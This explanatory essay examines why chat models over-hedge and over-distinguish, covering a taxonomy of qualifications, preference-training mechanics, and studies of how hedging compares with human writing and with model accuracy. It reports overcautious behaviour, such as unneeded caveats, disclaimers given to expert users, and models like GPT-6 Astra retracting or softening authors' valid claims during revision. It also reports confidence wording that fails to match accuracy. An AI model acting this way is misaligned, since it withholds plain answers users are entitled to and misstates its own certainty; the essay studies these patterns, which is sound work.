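# Why language models over-hedge and over-distinguish, and whether training causes it

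## What over-hedging and over-distinguishing are, and what would make them training artefacts

Chat models such as ChatGPT and Claude are language models trained further to answer questions in conversation. They often add qualifications that the question does not need. Over-hedging means using more hedges ("perhaps", "in some cases") or warnings than the evidence, the question and the kind of text call for. Over-distinguishing means drawing a distinction, or replacing a claim with a narrower one, when the difference does not affect the answer.

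Caleb Horn complained of both in *Performative faux-sophisticated hedging and minor reflexive disagreeableness in frontier models*, a short post on the forum LessWrong dated 20 November 2026. He finds that the newest models from OpenAI and Anthropic keep adding caveats to his premises or conclusions, or disagreeing with them in minor ways, often without good reason. He gives an example from Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5: "the literal claim is wrong, but a weaker version of it is plausible". Horn writes that he sees such sentences constantly, with little relation to whether the claim is true, and that sometimes the answer is just yes or no.

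He suggests three possible explanations, each as a question. The models may be avoiding sycophancy, which means telling users what they want to hear. They may be imitating nuance because knowledgeable people sound nuanced. Or reinforcement learning, a kind of training that makes high-scoring behaviour more frequent, may have rewarded caveats and "sharpening".

This is one user's observation. Horn gives no counts, and he quotes the sentence without the conversation around it, so a reader can't tell whether the literal claim was wrong. If it was, the sentence may have been a good answer. After Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.8 earlier in the year, Gizmodo's *Claude Got an ‘Honesty’ Upgrade* quoted a similar complaint from a Reddit user, that "every single response now comes with a little asterisk", and also quoted users who welcomed the change.

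### Four kinds of qualification

Complaints like Horn's cover several behaviours, and a model could do a lot of one and very little of another. Four need separate names.

- A hedge about truth lowers the writer's commitment to a claim: "Canberra is probably the capital of Australia."
- A caveat or disclaimer leaves the claim as it is and adds a sentence that limits it or warns about it: "This is general information, so please consult a doctor."
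- Refusal to take a side presents a question as open: "People hold different views on whether the Moon landings happened."
- A needless distinction separates two things where the separation changes nothing for the person asking: "The shop isn't closed, it's just not open at the moment."

Needless distinctions often take the form "not X but Y". They also include the swap in Horn's quotation, where the model replaces the claim under discussion with a weaker one. Both resemble epanorthosis, a rhetorical figure in which speakers correct what they have just said. *Artificial Epanorthosis* (Boggia, 2026) separates corrections that upgrade a claim ("he is good, indeed excellent") from those that downgrade it ("it is a disaster, well, a setback") and those that change its substance. The advertising line "This is not a course. It is a journey of transformation" is an upgrade, while Horn's sentence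 is a downgrade. Boggia counts only emphatic corrections, so the counts are relevant to the "not X but Y" habit but don't show whether models also tend to swap in weaker claims.

Wording alone can't settle whether a distinction is needless. *I would rather quit NLP than read another paper like this* (2026), a study of contrastive phrasing in research papers, points out that a useful contrast and a gratuitous one may share the same phrase. Peng, Jing and colleagues (2026), in *Not X, but When*, offer a test based on context. They studied the Mandarin equivalent of "not X, but Y", starting from the philosopher Paul Grice's view that a contribution to a conversation should be relevant and give as much information as the exchange requires and no more.

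Their annotators follow a decision tree. They first check whether the sentence rejects something true, attributes a view to somebody who doesn't hold it, or distracts the reader from the subject. If it has none of these defects, they ask whether it really rejects X and puts Y in its place, whether something in the context makes X a live alternative, and whether the rejection settles anything still open. A use that passes every check is "substantive". A use that fails any of the last three is "optional", meaning correct but unneeded.

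One of their examples is the sentence "the bottleneck is not the CPU, but disk I/O". The denial is substantive if a user has reported that a faster processor didn't help. It is optional if nobody has mentioned the processor or the answer has already ruled it out. Two sports texts show the same difference. In a victory speech, a swimmer with a history of injury remembers not the moment of touching the wall but every morning of the past years. That denial is substantive because a new champion would naturally think of the finish. A commentary on Lionel Messi's World Cup title denies that he took the title "because he finally won", which is optional because nobody had put forward that view.

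Of 307 uses of the construction by five commercial models, four were labelled defective and 52.8% optional, so the uses were far more often unnecessary than wrong. A language model, Claude Sonnet 5.5, assigned the labels, which were then audited. The test covers only one construction in one language.

The same idea applies to the other behaviours, but the context must supply something different for each. A hedge about truth is warranted only if there is a real chance that the claim is false, a caveat only if some risk or limit matters to this reader, and neutrality only if informed people actually disagree.

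### A settled question with too many qualifications

Suppose someone asks whether antibiotics cure the common cold. A complete answer is: "No. Viruses cause colds, and antibiotics act on bacteria." An over-qualified reply might run:

> It's generally thought that antibiotics probably don't cure colds, though views differ. The issue isn't that antibiotics are weak, but that they act on bacteria. The literal claim that they are useless for a cold goes too far; a more defensible version is that they don't remove the virus. This is general information and no substitute for medical advice.

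| Words in the reply | Type | Why the question does not need them |
|---|---|---|
| "It's generally thought", "probably" | Hedge about truth | Medicine has no serious doubt about the answer |
| "though views differ" | Refusal to take a side | Informed people don't disagree on this |
| "The issue isn't that antibiotics are weak" | Needless distinction ("not X but Y") | Nobody had suggested that they were weak |
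| "The literal claim ... goes too far; a more defensible version is ..." | Needless distinction (swap for a weaker claim) | The person made no such claim, and the answer is "no" on either version |
| "This is general information ..." | Caveat | The person asked about a fact and described no symptoms |

The reply does contain the useful fact, that antibiotics act on bacteria, halfway through its second sentence. Whether a hedge or distinction is excessive also depends on the question. Someone who asks whether to take antibiotics three weeks into a cold, with a new fever, would benefit from hearing the difference between a viral cold and a bacterial infection that can follow one, and from advice about seeing a doctor.

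### How an assistant is made

Developers train an assistant in stages, and each stage could teach it to over-hedge or over-distinguish. They first train a base model only to predict the next piece of text in a very large collection of writing, and the model picks up the habits of that writing, including its hedges. In supervised fine-tuning (SFT), they then train the model to imitate example answers to users' requests.

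In the next stage, preference training, people or other models compare answers, and training makes the preferred ones more likely. One method trains a reward model to score answers, then uses reinforcement learning to raise the scores of the language model's answers. Another, direct preference optimisation (DPO), trains the language model directly on pairs of preferred and rejected answers, without a separate reward model.

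In either case developers usually hold the model close to where it started. Bhalla, Loeffler and colleagues (2026), in *Anatomy of Post-Training*, give the standard formula for the ideal result of that compromise:

$$\pi_*(y \mid x) \propto \pi_0(y \mid x)\,\exp\!\left(\frac{r(x,y)}{\beta}\right)$$

Here $x$ is the question, $y$ an answer, $\pi_0$ the model before this stage, $\pi_*$ the model after it, $r$ the reward, and $\beta$ the weight of the penalty for moving away from $\pi_0$. Now take a minimal pair: a hedged answer $h$ and a plain answer $p$ that differ in the hedge and nothing else. Dividing the formula for one by the formula for the other gives

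$$\frac{\pi_*(h \mid x)}{\pi_*(p \mid x)} = \frac{\pi_0(h \mid x)}{\pi_0(p \mid x)}\,\exp\!\left(\frac{r(x,h)-r(x,p)}{\beta}\right)$$

Suppose the plain answer starts out twice as likely as the hedged one, the hedged answer gets 0.2 more reward, and $\beta$ is 0.1. Training then multiplies the odds of the hedged answer by $e^2$, about 7.4, making it 3.7 times as likely as the plain one. Real training only approximates this ideal, but the formula shows how a slight preference among judges could grow into a strong habit.

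Many developers also apply reinforcement learning to tasks with a checkable result, such as solving a mathematics problem or writing a program that must pass tests. If the check covers only the result, the training has little direct influence on the wording around that result.

Finally, a company that builds a product on the model can add a system prompt, which contains standing instructions that users may not see. *Claude's Constitution* (2026), Anthropic's description of how it wants Claude to behave, gives the example of an airline's customer-service application with the instruction "Do not discuss current weather conditions even if asked to." If a customer asks about the weather there and gets an evasive reply, the cause is the airline's instruction, so the reply is not evidence about the model's training.

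Not every stage of post-training, the training that follows the base model, pushes models towards caution. *The Alignment Paradox* (Huang, Li and colleagues, 2026) compared base models with their instruction-tuned versions and found that the tuned versions gave 10 to 35 times as many wrong answers to which they assigned a probability of at least 95%. This measures numerical confidence, which could rise even as the model used "perhaps" more often in its prose.

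### Learned, intended or an artefact

Calling over-hedging "learned" explains very little, because a chat model has learned nearly everything it does, including grammar and answering questions at all. A training artefact is, more specifically, a behaviour that training produced although nobody aimed for it, and that doesn't serve the purpose of the training. Bhalla and colleagues describe "off-target behaviors" in much the same sense. A reward combines many goals into one number, and some features of an answer may go along with a high number though nobody meant to reward them. If the better-informed answers in a set of comparisons also carry more caveats, the model can learn to add caveats along with the information, or in place of it.

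To decide whether a habit is a training artefact, we need to know which stage of training produced it, whether anyone intended it, and whether it reflects real uncertainty or a real difference.

It can be hard to tell whether a developer intended its model to hedge. In 2024 OpenAI published its Model Spec, a list of rules for its models' behaviour, with "Express uncertainty" and "Don't try to change anyone's mind" among the defaults. It said it would use the document to guide the people who carry out preference training. By March 2026, OpenAI was promoting a new model for dropping "unnecessary caveats" (*GPT‑5.3 Instant*, 2026). In one of its before-and-after examples, a user asks for help with the trajectory of a long-distance arrow. The older model opens with a paragraph on what it can't help with, while the newer one goes straight to the calculation.

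These two positions are compatible. A developer can want a model to express doubt and still get far more qualification than it wanted, in which case only the excess is a candidate for an artefact. The same distinction applies to Claude Opus 4.8, which Anthropic described as more likely to flag uncertainties about its work. A written rule that asks for a behaviour doesn't prove that the rule caused it. Anthropic says that its constitution directly shapes Claude's behaviour, but also that Claude's outputs might not always live up to it.

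Whether a habit tracks anything real is separate from whether anyone intended it. A company might deliberately put the same disclaimer on every medical answer, even trivial ones, which would be irritating but not an artefact. A model might also pick up hedges from cautious writers without anyone intending it, and use them mostly where its answers are unreliable, which would be a by-product worth keeping.

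Horn calls the hedging "performative". In *Saying More Than They Know*, Bakhshi (2026) proposes a measure based on a similar contrast, the ratio of genuine to performed markers of knowledge or doubt. A model's hedge about whether something is true could be called performative if it appears as often on right answers as on wrong ones. The word need not imply that the model is inwardly pretending.

### Five accounts of the habit

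Five explanations compete.

- Imitation: models qualify their answers because the human writing and the example answers they learned from do so.
- Rewards for looking careful: the people and reward models that judge answers prefer the ones that sound careful, and preference training amplifies that preference.
- Requested caution: developers wrote rules calling for uncertainty, neutrality and warnings, and trained their models to follow them.
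- Generation: a model writes from left to right and can't delete what it has written, so second thoughts and corrections stay in the finished answer.
- Real uncertainty: models hedge more where they are more likely to be wrong, as in *Wrong with Confidence* (2026), where hedges appeared on 24.7% of wrong answers and 11.1% of right ones.

Several of these accounts can be true together. In the formula for preference training, the model's earlier tendency and the reward multiply each other, so a habit that began as imitation can grow because judges like it. Boggia combines three of the accounts to explain "not X but Y". He attributes the pattern mainly to promotional prose in the training text and to preference tuning, with left-to-right generation as an amplifier, but concedes that he inferred this without testing it. Of Horn's guesses, the one about performed nuance belongs with imitation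 and the one about reinforcement learning belongs with rewards. The one about sycophancy could belong with rewards or requested caution, depending on whether raters marked flattery down or developers wrote a rule against it.

The mixture of causes may also differ from one behaviour to another. If medical disclaimers come mostly from written rules and needless distinctions mostly from rewards, as they could, then we would learn little about one from evidence about the other. Only some of the five accounts make the habit an artefact. Imitation, rewards and generation do so when the qualification is needless and nobody asked for it. Requested caution is an artefact only where it goes beyond the request, and a hedge that reflects a real chance of error isn't over-hedging.

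## How often models hedge and qualify, compared with people

In most counts, models use fewer hedges about whether a claim is true than people doing the same task. This matters because all five accounts try to explain why models hedge and qualify too much. The best evidence that they do is from 2026, when recent GPT models were found to add unneeded qualifications to scientific writing they were asked to check. Results also vary by kind of text, and some depend heavily on how researchers count.

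### Counting hedges

The simplest way to measure hedging is to count words and phrases from a fixed list, which anyone can repeat exactly. *Loop-Back Authority in LLM Agent Teams* (2026), an experiment on teams of language models that write reports together, uses a list of 51 single words, including "may", "perhaps", "generally" and "approximately", and 18 phrases, and reports the number of matches per 1,000 words. The program counts phrases first and then hides them, so that the "possible" in "it is possible" isn't counted again.

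Searching for hedges from a word list also produces errors that no reader would make. The search counts "may" as a hedge in "You may leave early", where it gives permission rather than expressing doubt. Because the search ignores capital letters, it would also count the month of May. And it misses expressions of doubt that the list's makers didn't foresee, such as "don't quote me on this".

In *Relying on the Unreliable*, Zhou, Hwang and colleagues (2024) reduced this problem by building their list from the answers they were studying. They read the answers, wrote search patterns for the expressions they found, and checked random samples of 100 by hand. After six rounds, the patterns were over 90% accurate. The final list had 76 strengtheners, which express certainty ("I'm certain"), and 105 weakeners, which express uncertainty ("I'm not sure"). They counted an answer with neither as a plain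 statement. They warn that other researchers may need to adapt the list to other text.

A classifier (a model trained on sentences that people have labelled) can use the words around "may" to decide whether it expresses doubt. *Defensive Writing in GPT Models* (Liao, Huang and colleagues, 2026) traces this work to collections of biomedical text in which annotators marked expressions of uncertainty and the words they affected. A classifier trained on biomedical text could do badly on chat. Zhou and colleagues point out that classifiers are also less transparent than a list of patterns.

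Liao and colleagues used a language model to label every sentence in each text by comparing it with the material the writer had worked from. Unlike a word list, this method can separate a limitation that appears in the source from one that the writer added. To test the model, the researchers planted unsupported qualifications in texts, along with claims and genuine limitations. It caught 97% of the unsupported qualifications and wrongly flagged 6% of the claims and genuine limitations.

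The same researchers asked a model to decide which of a paper's claims were overstated, showing it only the paper's method and results. Two PhD students checked a sample of its labels. They agreed with 9 of the 12 "supported" labels and none of the 12 "overstated" labels, so the researchers drew no conclusions from the model's judgments. A judge that labels sound claims as overstated would make a model that narrows every claim look well justified.

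Length is a problem for all these methods. Suppose hedges occur at a steady rate of $\lambda$ per 100 words, independently of each other. The chance that an answer of $n$ words contains at least one is

$$1 - e^{-\lambda n/100}$$

If hedges occur independently at an average rate of one per 200 words, a 50-word answer has a 22% chance of containing at least one, and a 500-word answer has a 92% chance. A model that writes longer answers will hedge in a larger share of them, even if its rate per word stays the same. Measuring hedges per 100 or 1,000 words corrects for length, but the total number in a long answer may still bother readers.

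### Too much compared with what?

A count only gives an amount. To call it too much, we need a standard.

One way to judge whether a model hedges too much is by accuracy, since an answer that is almost sure to be right doesn't need a hedge. Another is to compare the model with human writers, which is fair only if both are writing the same kind of text. *How Human-Like Are Large Language Models?* (2026) compares grammatical features across several kinds of text. Some differences from human writing appeared in every kind, such as the models' longer words, while others appeared in only one, such as extra split infinitives in academic writing. Hedging could vary in the same way, so a comparison of chat answers with newspaper articles might only measure the difference between chat and newspapers. The human rate also isn't necessarily the right one, because a model that knows more than the people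 in the comparison should hedge less than they do.

What matters most to users is whether a qualification helps them, and experts' edits to a model's drafts are some evidence of this. *Examine Clinicians' Modification of Hedging Language in Ambient AI Documentation* (2026) covers software that listens to a consultation and drafts the doctor's notes. When clinicians replaced passages in the drafts, they removed 6,990 hedges and added 10,381, and the share of these passages with at least one hedge rose from 8.1% to 10.8%. They included another 77,981 hedges in wholly new text. This suggests that the drafts hedged too little for the clinicians, though some of the new hedges may have come with new and uncertain findings.

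When Zhou and colleagues showed people trivia questions with the beginning of a model's answer, the participants chose to rely on plain statements without hedges nearly 90% of the time, about as often as on answers marked as certain. So readers treat a plain answer much like a confident one, at least when they have no other way to judge it.

### Hedges in answers and advice

In 2023, chat models rarely hedged on exam questions. Zhou and colleagues put 284 questions from MMLU, a multiple-choice test covering 57 subjects, to nine models from OpenAI, Meta and Anthropic, including GPT-4 and Claude 2. They combined each question with 49 prompts, for a total of 125,244 queries. With the plain prompt, about 5% of answers contained any marker of certainty or uncertainty. The share rose to 16% when the prompt asked for step-by-step reasoning, and to 65% when it asked the model to express its certainty.

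Even with encouragement, the models expressed confidence more often than uncertainty. Across all prompts except the plain one, 20% of answers contained a strengthener and 14% a weakener. Six of the nine models used significantly more strengtheners than weakeners, while two smaller ones, LLaMA-2 7B and Claude Instant, used more weakeners.

These models are now about three years old, and multiple-choice questions encourage short answers such as "(A)", which can't include a hedge. The patterns also covered only expressions of confidence, so the 5% figure doesn't measure disclaimers or needless distinctions. It is still evidence against the idea that chat models have always hedged by default.

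Later comparisons with people mostly give the same result. In *When Large Language Models are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Humans, and Why* (2025), people and models tried to persuade quiz takers. The people used hedging terms roughly 40% more often than Claude 3.5 Sonnet and DeepSeek v3, while the models used many more "maximizers", words of extreme emphasis such as "absolutely". Trying to persuade someone is a reason to sound certain, but the people and the models both had that reason.

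*Human and LLM Facilitation in Collaborative Design Meetings* (2026) compared people who ran design meetings with Llama, Meta's model, doing the same job, and found a weak effect in the same direction. The people used 116 hedges in total and the model used 94, but at least half of the turns on each side contained nothing on the study's word list. That list also included expressions of empathy, which were more common in the model's turns (30 against 3). *Consistent but Miscalibrated* (2026) cites a 2025 study by Ulmer and colleagues that also found limited use of hedging language, because models favoured helpfulness and decisiveness. All these comparisons involve older models than the ones Horn complains about.

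An automated audit of another older model, OpenAI's gpt-4o-mini, also found missing hedges. *Reliable Behavior Discovery via False Discovery Rate Control* (Madras, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes a system in which one model proposes a pattern in another model's behaviour, writes questions to test it, and applies a statistical test designed to limit the expected share of false findings. In one task, the system looked for contested topics on which gpt-4o-mini often answered without any hedging words. Questions on such topics include "Do seed oils cause systemic inflammation?" A pattern counted if the rate of unhedged answers was significantly above 33%.

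With 600 questions per run, the system reported about 12 such patterns on average, and nearly all held up when the researchers tested each with 100 new questions. They also asked gpt-4o-mini to describe its own behaviour. Its descriptions produced 7.5 patterns per run, but fewer than one held up, so users are unlikely to learn much about a model's hedging by asking it.

The researchers chose the 33% threshold, assuming that a well-calibrated model would hedge on contested topics at least 67% of the time. Their method could also misclassify balanced answers as overconfident. For example, "Some historians blame invaders, others blame drought" takes no side but may contain no word on the list. The bigger limitation is that the audit looked only for missing hedges. Searching for hedged answers to settled questions would test the complaint about over-hedging directly.

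### "Not X but Y" against human rates

Boggia compared the rate of emphatic "not X but Y" in human writing with the rate in texts by three sizes of Claude: Haiku, Sonnet and Opus. His detector searches English text for "not X, but Y", "not only X but Y", and the same contrast split over two sentences. The prompts asked for a genre and didn't mention correction or rhetoric. He cut all the texts into windows of a few hundred words and counted matches per 10,000 words. He then defined an Epanorthosis Index for each genre $g$:

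$$EI_g = \frac{D_g}{H_g}$$

Here $D_g$ is the models' rate and $H_g$ the human rate, so an index of 1 means the models match people. In the table, $p$ is the probability of a difference at least as large as the observed one if human and model texts didn't really differ.

| Genre | Human texts | Human rate | Model rate | Index | $p$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Encyclopedic | Wikipedia | 1.2 | 1.4 | 1.2 | 1.00 |
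| Journalism | Wikinews | 2.4 | 2.0 | 0.9 | 0.89 |
| Academic abstracts | Research abstracts | 3.6 | 7.8 | 2.2 | 0.28 |
| Fiction | Conan Doyle | 7.5 | 4.1 | 0.5 | 0.38 |
| Informal question-and-answer | Stack Exchange | 8.2 | 1.3 | 0.2 | 0.05 |
| Argument | Mill's *On Liberty* | 17.2 | 22.0 | 1.3 | 0.37 |
| Oratory | Lincoln, Jefferson and others | 14.9 | 33.5 | 2.2 | 0.03 |

In speeches, the models used the construction about twice as often as people did. Sonnet and Opus accounted for the difference, with rates of 37 and 46, while Haiku's rate of 15 was close to the human rate. In informal question-and-answer writing, the genre nearest to chat, the models used it about a fifth as often as people did. In encyclopedic prose, journalism and argument, models and people used it at similar rates.

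Boggia himself says these results are only a first signal. All three models share a developer and a training process, and each genre had only 17 to 28 windows of model text. The human speeches, arguments and stories date from the nineteenth and early twentieth centuries, so differences between the human and model text may partly reflect when the human text was written. He also ran seven tests without correcting for multiple comparisons. A strict correction would require $p$ to be below about 0.007, and the results for oratory and question-and-answer don't meet that threshold.

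The detector also produces false matches. Boggia checked an Italian version against 206 windows labelled by two annotators, who often disagreed about what counted as a correction. After they settled their disagreements, 82% of the detector's matches in model text were real corrections, compared with only 17% of those in human text, where people mostly used the same words for ordinary contrasts. The false matches inflate the human rate and so lower the index.

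If the Italian percentages applied to the English counts, keeping only the genuine matches would multiply every index by 0.82/0.17, or about 4.8. Oratory would rise from 2.2 to nearly 11, and question-and-answer from 0.16 to about 0.8, which is close to the human rate. These aren't estimates of the true values, because Boggia didn't validate the English detector separately and the share of genuine matches varies by genre. But they show that the apparent underuse in question-and-answer writing could be a detector error, which would also make overuse in speeches look smaller than it is.

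The counts give some support to the complaint about "not X but Y" in speeches, but very little in ordinary answers. They also don't show how many uses were needless. Peng and colleagues' Mandarin study, in which about half of the uses were optional, suggests that a model could match the human rate and still often use the construction where the context doesn't call for it.

### Qualifications that models drop and add

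When models summarise research, qualifications tend to disappear. *Generalization Bias in Large Language Model Summarization of Scientific Research* (Peters and Chin-Yee, 2025) compared models' summaries with the original texts. It distinguished restricted conclusions, such as "the drug reduced pain in these patients", from generalised ones, such as "the drug reduces pain". It counted an overgeneralisation when a summary contained a generalised conclusion and the original contained none. The original was the standard because somebody who asks only for a summary hasn't asked for a stronger conclusion.

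A model may leave out some qualifications because the text it read lacked them. *Will AI be overconfident about academic research findings when reliant on abstracts?* (2026) reports that, in some fields, one model interpreted a paper's main result as stronger when it read the abstract than when it read the discussion. A model that can read only the abstract because of a paywall would then be relying on the more confident version, which the human authors wrote.

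Revision can have the opposite effect. Liao and colleagues gave 12 models 77 paragraphs from 20 computer science papers that appeared before ChatGPT, and asked the models to revise each paragraph to hold up under peer review. The models saw only the paragraph and a sentence about its place in the paper.

The judge model counted "ungrounded qualifications", sentences that restrict or question a claim without support in the original paragraph, such as one saying that the gains "do not by themselves establish" some conclusion. It also tracked what happened to each of the authors' claims. A claim counted as softened if the model being judged weakened it or limited it to the tested settings, and as retracted if that model wrote that the claim didn't hold or that nobody had shown it. The table gives some of the results.

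| Writer | Ungrounded qualifications per 100 words, results paragraphs | The same, discussion paragraphs | Claims softened | Claims retracted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human authors | 0.04 | 0.00 | – | – |
| GPT-4o | 0.04 | 0.00 | 15% | 0.2% |
| GPT-5.2 | 0.10 | 0.18 | 24% | 0.6% |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.47 | 0.32 | 28% | 0.6% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 1.30 | 1.32 | 38% | 7.9% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0.08 | 0.00 | 12% | 0.4% |
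| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 0.04 | 0.05 | 8% | 0.2% |
| Grok 4.7 | 0.18 | 0.54 | 17% | 1.0% |

The rate rises sharply across OpenAI's models, and Astra's rate is far higher than the human authors'. Different settings may account for part of the gap between companies, since the newer GPT models ran with high reasoning effort in this comparison and Claude Opus 5.5 ran without extended thinking.

The number of ungrounded qualifications models added depended heavily on the request. When Liao and colleagues asked only for polishing, no model added any, Astra included. When they asked for a scientifically accurate paragraph without mentioning review, Astra added about 80% as many as when they asked for one that would survive review. It added the most when they asked it to address a reviewer's likely concerns.

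They also had models review and revise their own paragraphs. After one round, three recent GPT models had retracted between 11% and 25% of the authors' claims, compared with 1.2% for Claude Opus 5.5, which used extended thinking this time. Repeated revision may also increase ordinary hedging. In *Loop-Back Authority in LLM Agent Teams*, hierarchical teams, which often redrafted their reports, used about 53% more hedges per 1,000 words than flat teams.

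The added caution was warranted more often in retractions than in qualifications. Two PhD students compared Astra's changes with the full papers, using the versions that addressed a reviewer's concerns and choosing mostly claims that the judge had marked as retracted. They agreed that Astra had changed 48 claims, and both found the change warranted in 28 cases and unnecessary in 10. Some of the original claims were therefore overstated. The students also examined 60 ungrounded qualifications, most of them by Astra and the rest by GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 5.5. Both judged 16 warranted, 3 wrong and 36 redundant, meaning correct but of no use to a careful reader.

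Four other PhD students read Astra's versions without knowing where they came from. They found the versions that addressed a reviewer's concerns harder to read than the polished ones (5.05 against 5.75 out of 7 for ease of reading), but answered every comprehension question correctly for both. The results from these two small groups of readers are fairly good evidence that this model over-qualifies on this task.

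These counts come closer than the others to measuring over-distinguishing in the wider sense, because they record when a model replaces a claim with a narrower one. But they don't match Horn's complaint very well. His example came from Claude Opus 5.5, which softened fewer claims than any of the GPT models. He was also describing how models respond to a user's opinion in conversation, while Liao and colleagues studied the editing of scientific papers. Models may respond to an opinion as they do to a request to check a claim, but that is a guess. There seems to be no published count of how often chat models reject the literal version of a user's claim and offer a weaker one, or of how often people do the same in reply to the same claims.

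## Whether the hedges track real uncertainty

The main alternative to the artefact account is that models hedge because the answer is uncertain. The model may not have learned the answer, the question may be ambiguous, or the answer may depend on facts about the asker, such as whether someone asking about a painkiller is pregnant. If this explanation is right, hedges should appear mostly in wrong answers and in answers to unclear questions, and disappear when the question is settled. Caveats should also change with the person asking.

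### Hedges on right and wrong answers

*Wrong with Confidence* examined hedges that models gave without being asked to. The researchers asked five models (Gemma 3, Gemma 4, gpt-oss-120b, Qwen3-Next and Nemotron 3 Super) 142 factual questions, each in a clear form and in a form with its subject removed. For example, a question about which tribe Geronimo led became "Of which tribe was this chief?"

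Two raters divided the answers between them and labelled the wording as hedged ("I think", "might"), assertive ("definitely") or qualified. The last label covered plain statements but also mild hedges such as "likely", so some answers that count as unhedged here did contain a hedge. Working back from the published percentages gives roughly these counts:

| | Wrong answers | Right answers | Share wrong |
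|---|---|---|---|
| Hedged | 128 | 72 | 64.0% |
| Not hedged | 390 | 579 | 40.2% |

The hedges carry some information, since they appeared on 24.7% of wrong answers and 11.1% of right ones. But a reader who double-checked only the hedged answers would miss about three-quarters of the errors.

A common summary of such results is the AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. Pick one wrong answer and one right answer at random. The AUROC is the chance that the wrong one is the more hedged of the two, counting a tie as half. A value of 0.5 is no better than a coin toss, and 1 is perfect separation. With only two labels, hedged or not, it depends on the hedging rates for wrong answers ($h_w$) and right answers ($h_r$):

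$$\text{AUROC} = \frac{1}{2} + \frac{h_w - h_r}{2} = 0.5 + \frac{0.247 - 0.111}{2} \approx 0.57$$

With all three labels, the researchers got 0.56.

Even informative hedges can be needless most of the time if the questions are easy. In this study, a hedge multiplied the odds of an error by about 2.2 (0.247 divided by 0.111). Suppose a model answers 98% of a user's questions correctly and hedges on wrong and right answers at those same two rates. About 96 of every 100 hedges would then be on right answers. The rates could well be lower on easy questions, but the example shows how hedges could track errors a little and still annoy a user who rarely sees an error.

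The questions and instructions may have weakened the link. The models were told to answer "accurately and concisely", which may have discouraged hedging. A quarter of the questions came from TruthfulQA, which tests whether models repeat common human falsehoods, and a model that has learned a falsehood can be confident in a wrong answer.

Other results range from no link between hedging and error to a strong one. In *MRI-Eval* (2026), a test of knowledge about MRI scanners, hedging in 5,460 free-text answers from four models predicted errors no better than chance. In *Don't Pick a Winner* (2026), a Qwen model was right in 79.9% of the answers it worded confidently, 41.7% of those with "I believe" or "likely", and 28.3% of those with "not sure" or "possibly". A Llama model's accuracy fell in the same order.

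The answers in that study had a separate part for what the model knew "as far as I know", which may have prompted it to grade its confidence. Even so, 67% of the Qwen answers contained no hedge word, and those were right 58.7% of the time. *Can Large Language Models Express Uncertainty Like Human?* (2025) also found that, by default, the confidence conveyed by most models' hedges poorly matched how often their answers were right. Explicit prompting or fine-tuning improved the match.

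### Unclear questions, settled questions and different askers

In *Wrong with Confidence*, removing the subject of a question raised the models' error rate on the questions they answered from 39.1% to 52.0%. Hedging on wrong answers rose only from 22.3% to 27.3%, a difference that could easily be chance. Only 5.7% of the answers to these incomplete questions stated an assumption or mentioned the missing context.

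The models did respond to the ambiguity in another way, asking for clarification or declining to answer 33.7% of the time. The raters at first marked many replies like "I'm not sure which team you're referring to" as wrong answers, and the researchers reclassified 247 of them. Because these replies express doubt, counting them as wrong would have made hedges look like a better warning of error than they are.

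For settled questions, the clearest test uses small logic puzzles. Mazzaccara, Bertolazzi and Bernardi (2026), in *Different Facets of Verbalised Overconfidence*, told the model Qwen3-4B that an object was in one of three boxes. The answer was certain if the story ruled out two boxes and open if it ruled out only one. The model consistently used certain wording in the settled cases. It also did so in 14% of the open cases, where "might" would have been correct.

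This is what the real-uncertainty account predicts, though the model expressed slightly too little doubt. But Qwen3-4B is a small model, and the researchers told it to answer from the available information and supplied the first words of its reply. A large model answering a chat question has many more chances to hedge.

Models added caveats about as often when users claimed expertise as when they didn't. *Wrong with Confidence* included 50 harmless safety questions, such as why one should never mix bleach and ammonia. Models added a caveat to 90.8% of answers when the user gave no identity, 94.4% when the user claimed to be a physician and 89.6% when the user claimed to be a pharmacology researcher. If caveats depended on what the user already knew, the experts should have received noticeably fewer. However, some questions were about ladders or grease fires, where medical training makes little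 difference to the risk.

Social setting can change how models express confidence even when the facts stay the same. In *Anthropomimetic Uncertainty*, Ulmer, Lorson and colleagues (2025) asked six commercial models the same 250 trivia questions in different roles, including an employee trying to impress a boss and a suspect under interrogation. In a neutral setting, most models either expressed their confidence in just one form, words or numbers, or didn't express it at all. When they played a citizen addressing a monarch, they almost always expressed it, often in both forms.

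The link between wording and accuracy also varied, from nearly perfect to reversed, with certainty expressed about wrong answers and doubt about right ones. The role-play probably exaggerates the effect, but the questions were identical, so their difficulty can't explain the change. People also hedge for social reasons. For example, "You might have misunderstood this paragraph" can be a polite way of saying "You misunderstood this paragraph."

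### Internal and expressed uncertainty

All these tests compare hedges with the truth, which a model can't check directly. A fairer test of whether a hedge is sincere compares it with the model's internal uncertainty, meaning how unsettled the answer is within the model. Researchers measure this uncertainty in two main ways.

One is to ask the same question repeatedly and see whether the answers agree. Ji, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Calibrating Verbal Uncertainty as a Linear Feature to Reduce Hallucinations*, group the sampled answers by meaning and calculate their semantic entropy:

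$$H = -\sum_c p_c \log p_c$$

Here $p_c$ is the share of answers with meaning $c$. If every sample names Canberra as the capital of Australia, $H$ is 0. If half name Canberra and half name Sydney, $H$ is $\log 2$, about 0.69. The other way is to train a probe, a simple model that takes the network's activations (the numbers the network computes while processing text) and predicts how much the answers would vary or whether the answer is right.

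Expressed uncertainty is how doubtful the wording sounds to a reader. Researchers usually have another language model rate it, after checking that model's ratings against people's.

Liu, Yona and colleagues (2025), in *MetaFaith*, compared the two in 16 models on ten sets of questions. They drew 20 extra answers to each question and scored how well the wording of each claim matched their agreement:

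$$F = 1 - \frac{1}{N}\sum_{n=1}^{N} \left|\text{dec}(A_n) - \text{conf}(A_n)\right|$$

An answer contains $N$ claims. For each claim $A_n$, $\text{dec}(A_n)$ is how decisive the claim sounds and $\text{conf}(A_n)$ is the share of the extra answers that agree with it, both on a scale from 0 to 1. To get a model's overall score, the researchers averaged $F$ so that each level of confidence counted equally.

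Without a request to express doubt, models scored around 0.5 or lower. A model that never hedges would also score about 0.5, because its decisiveness is always 1, so $F$ equals its confidence, which averages 0.5 over all levels. The models wrote almost fully decisive answers even when their samples disagreed widely. Asking them to express doubt raised the score by up to 0.2. On factual questions, these models mostly failed by hedging too little, and the study doesn't support the idea that they hedged when they were sure.

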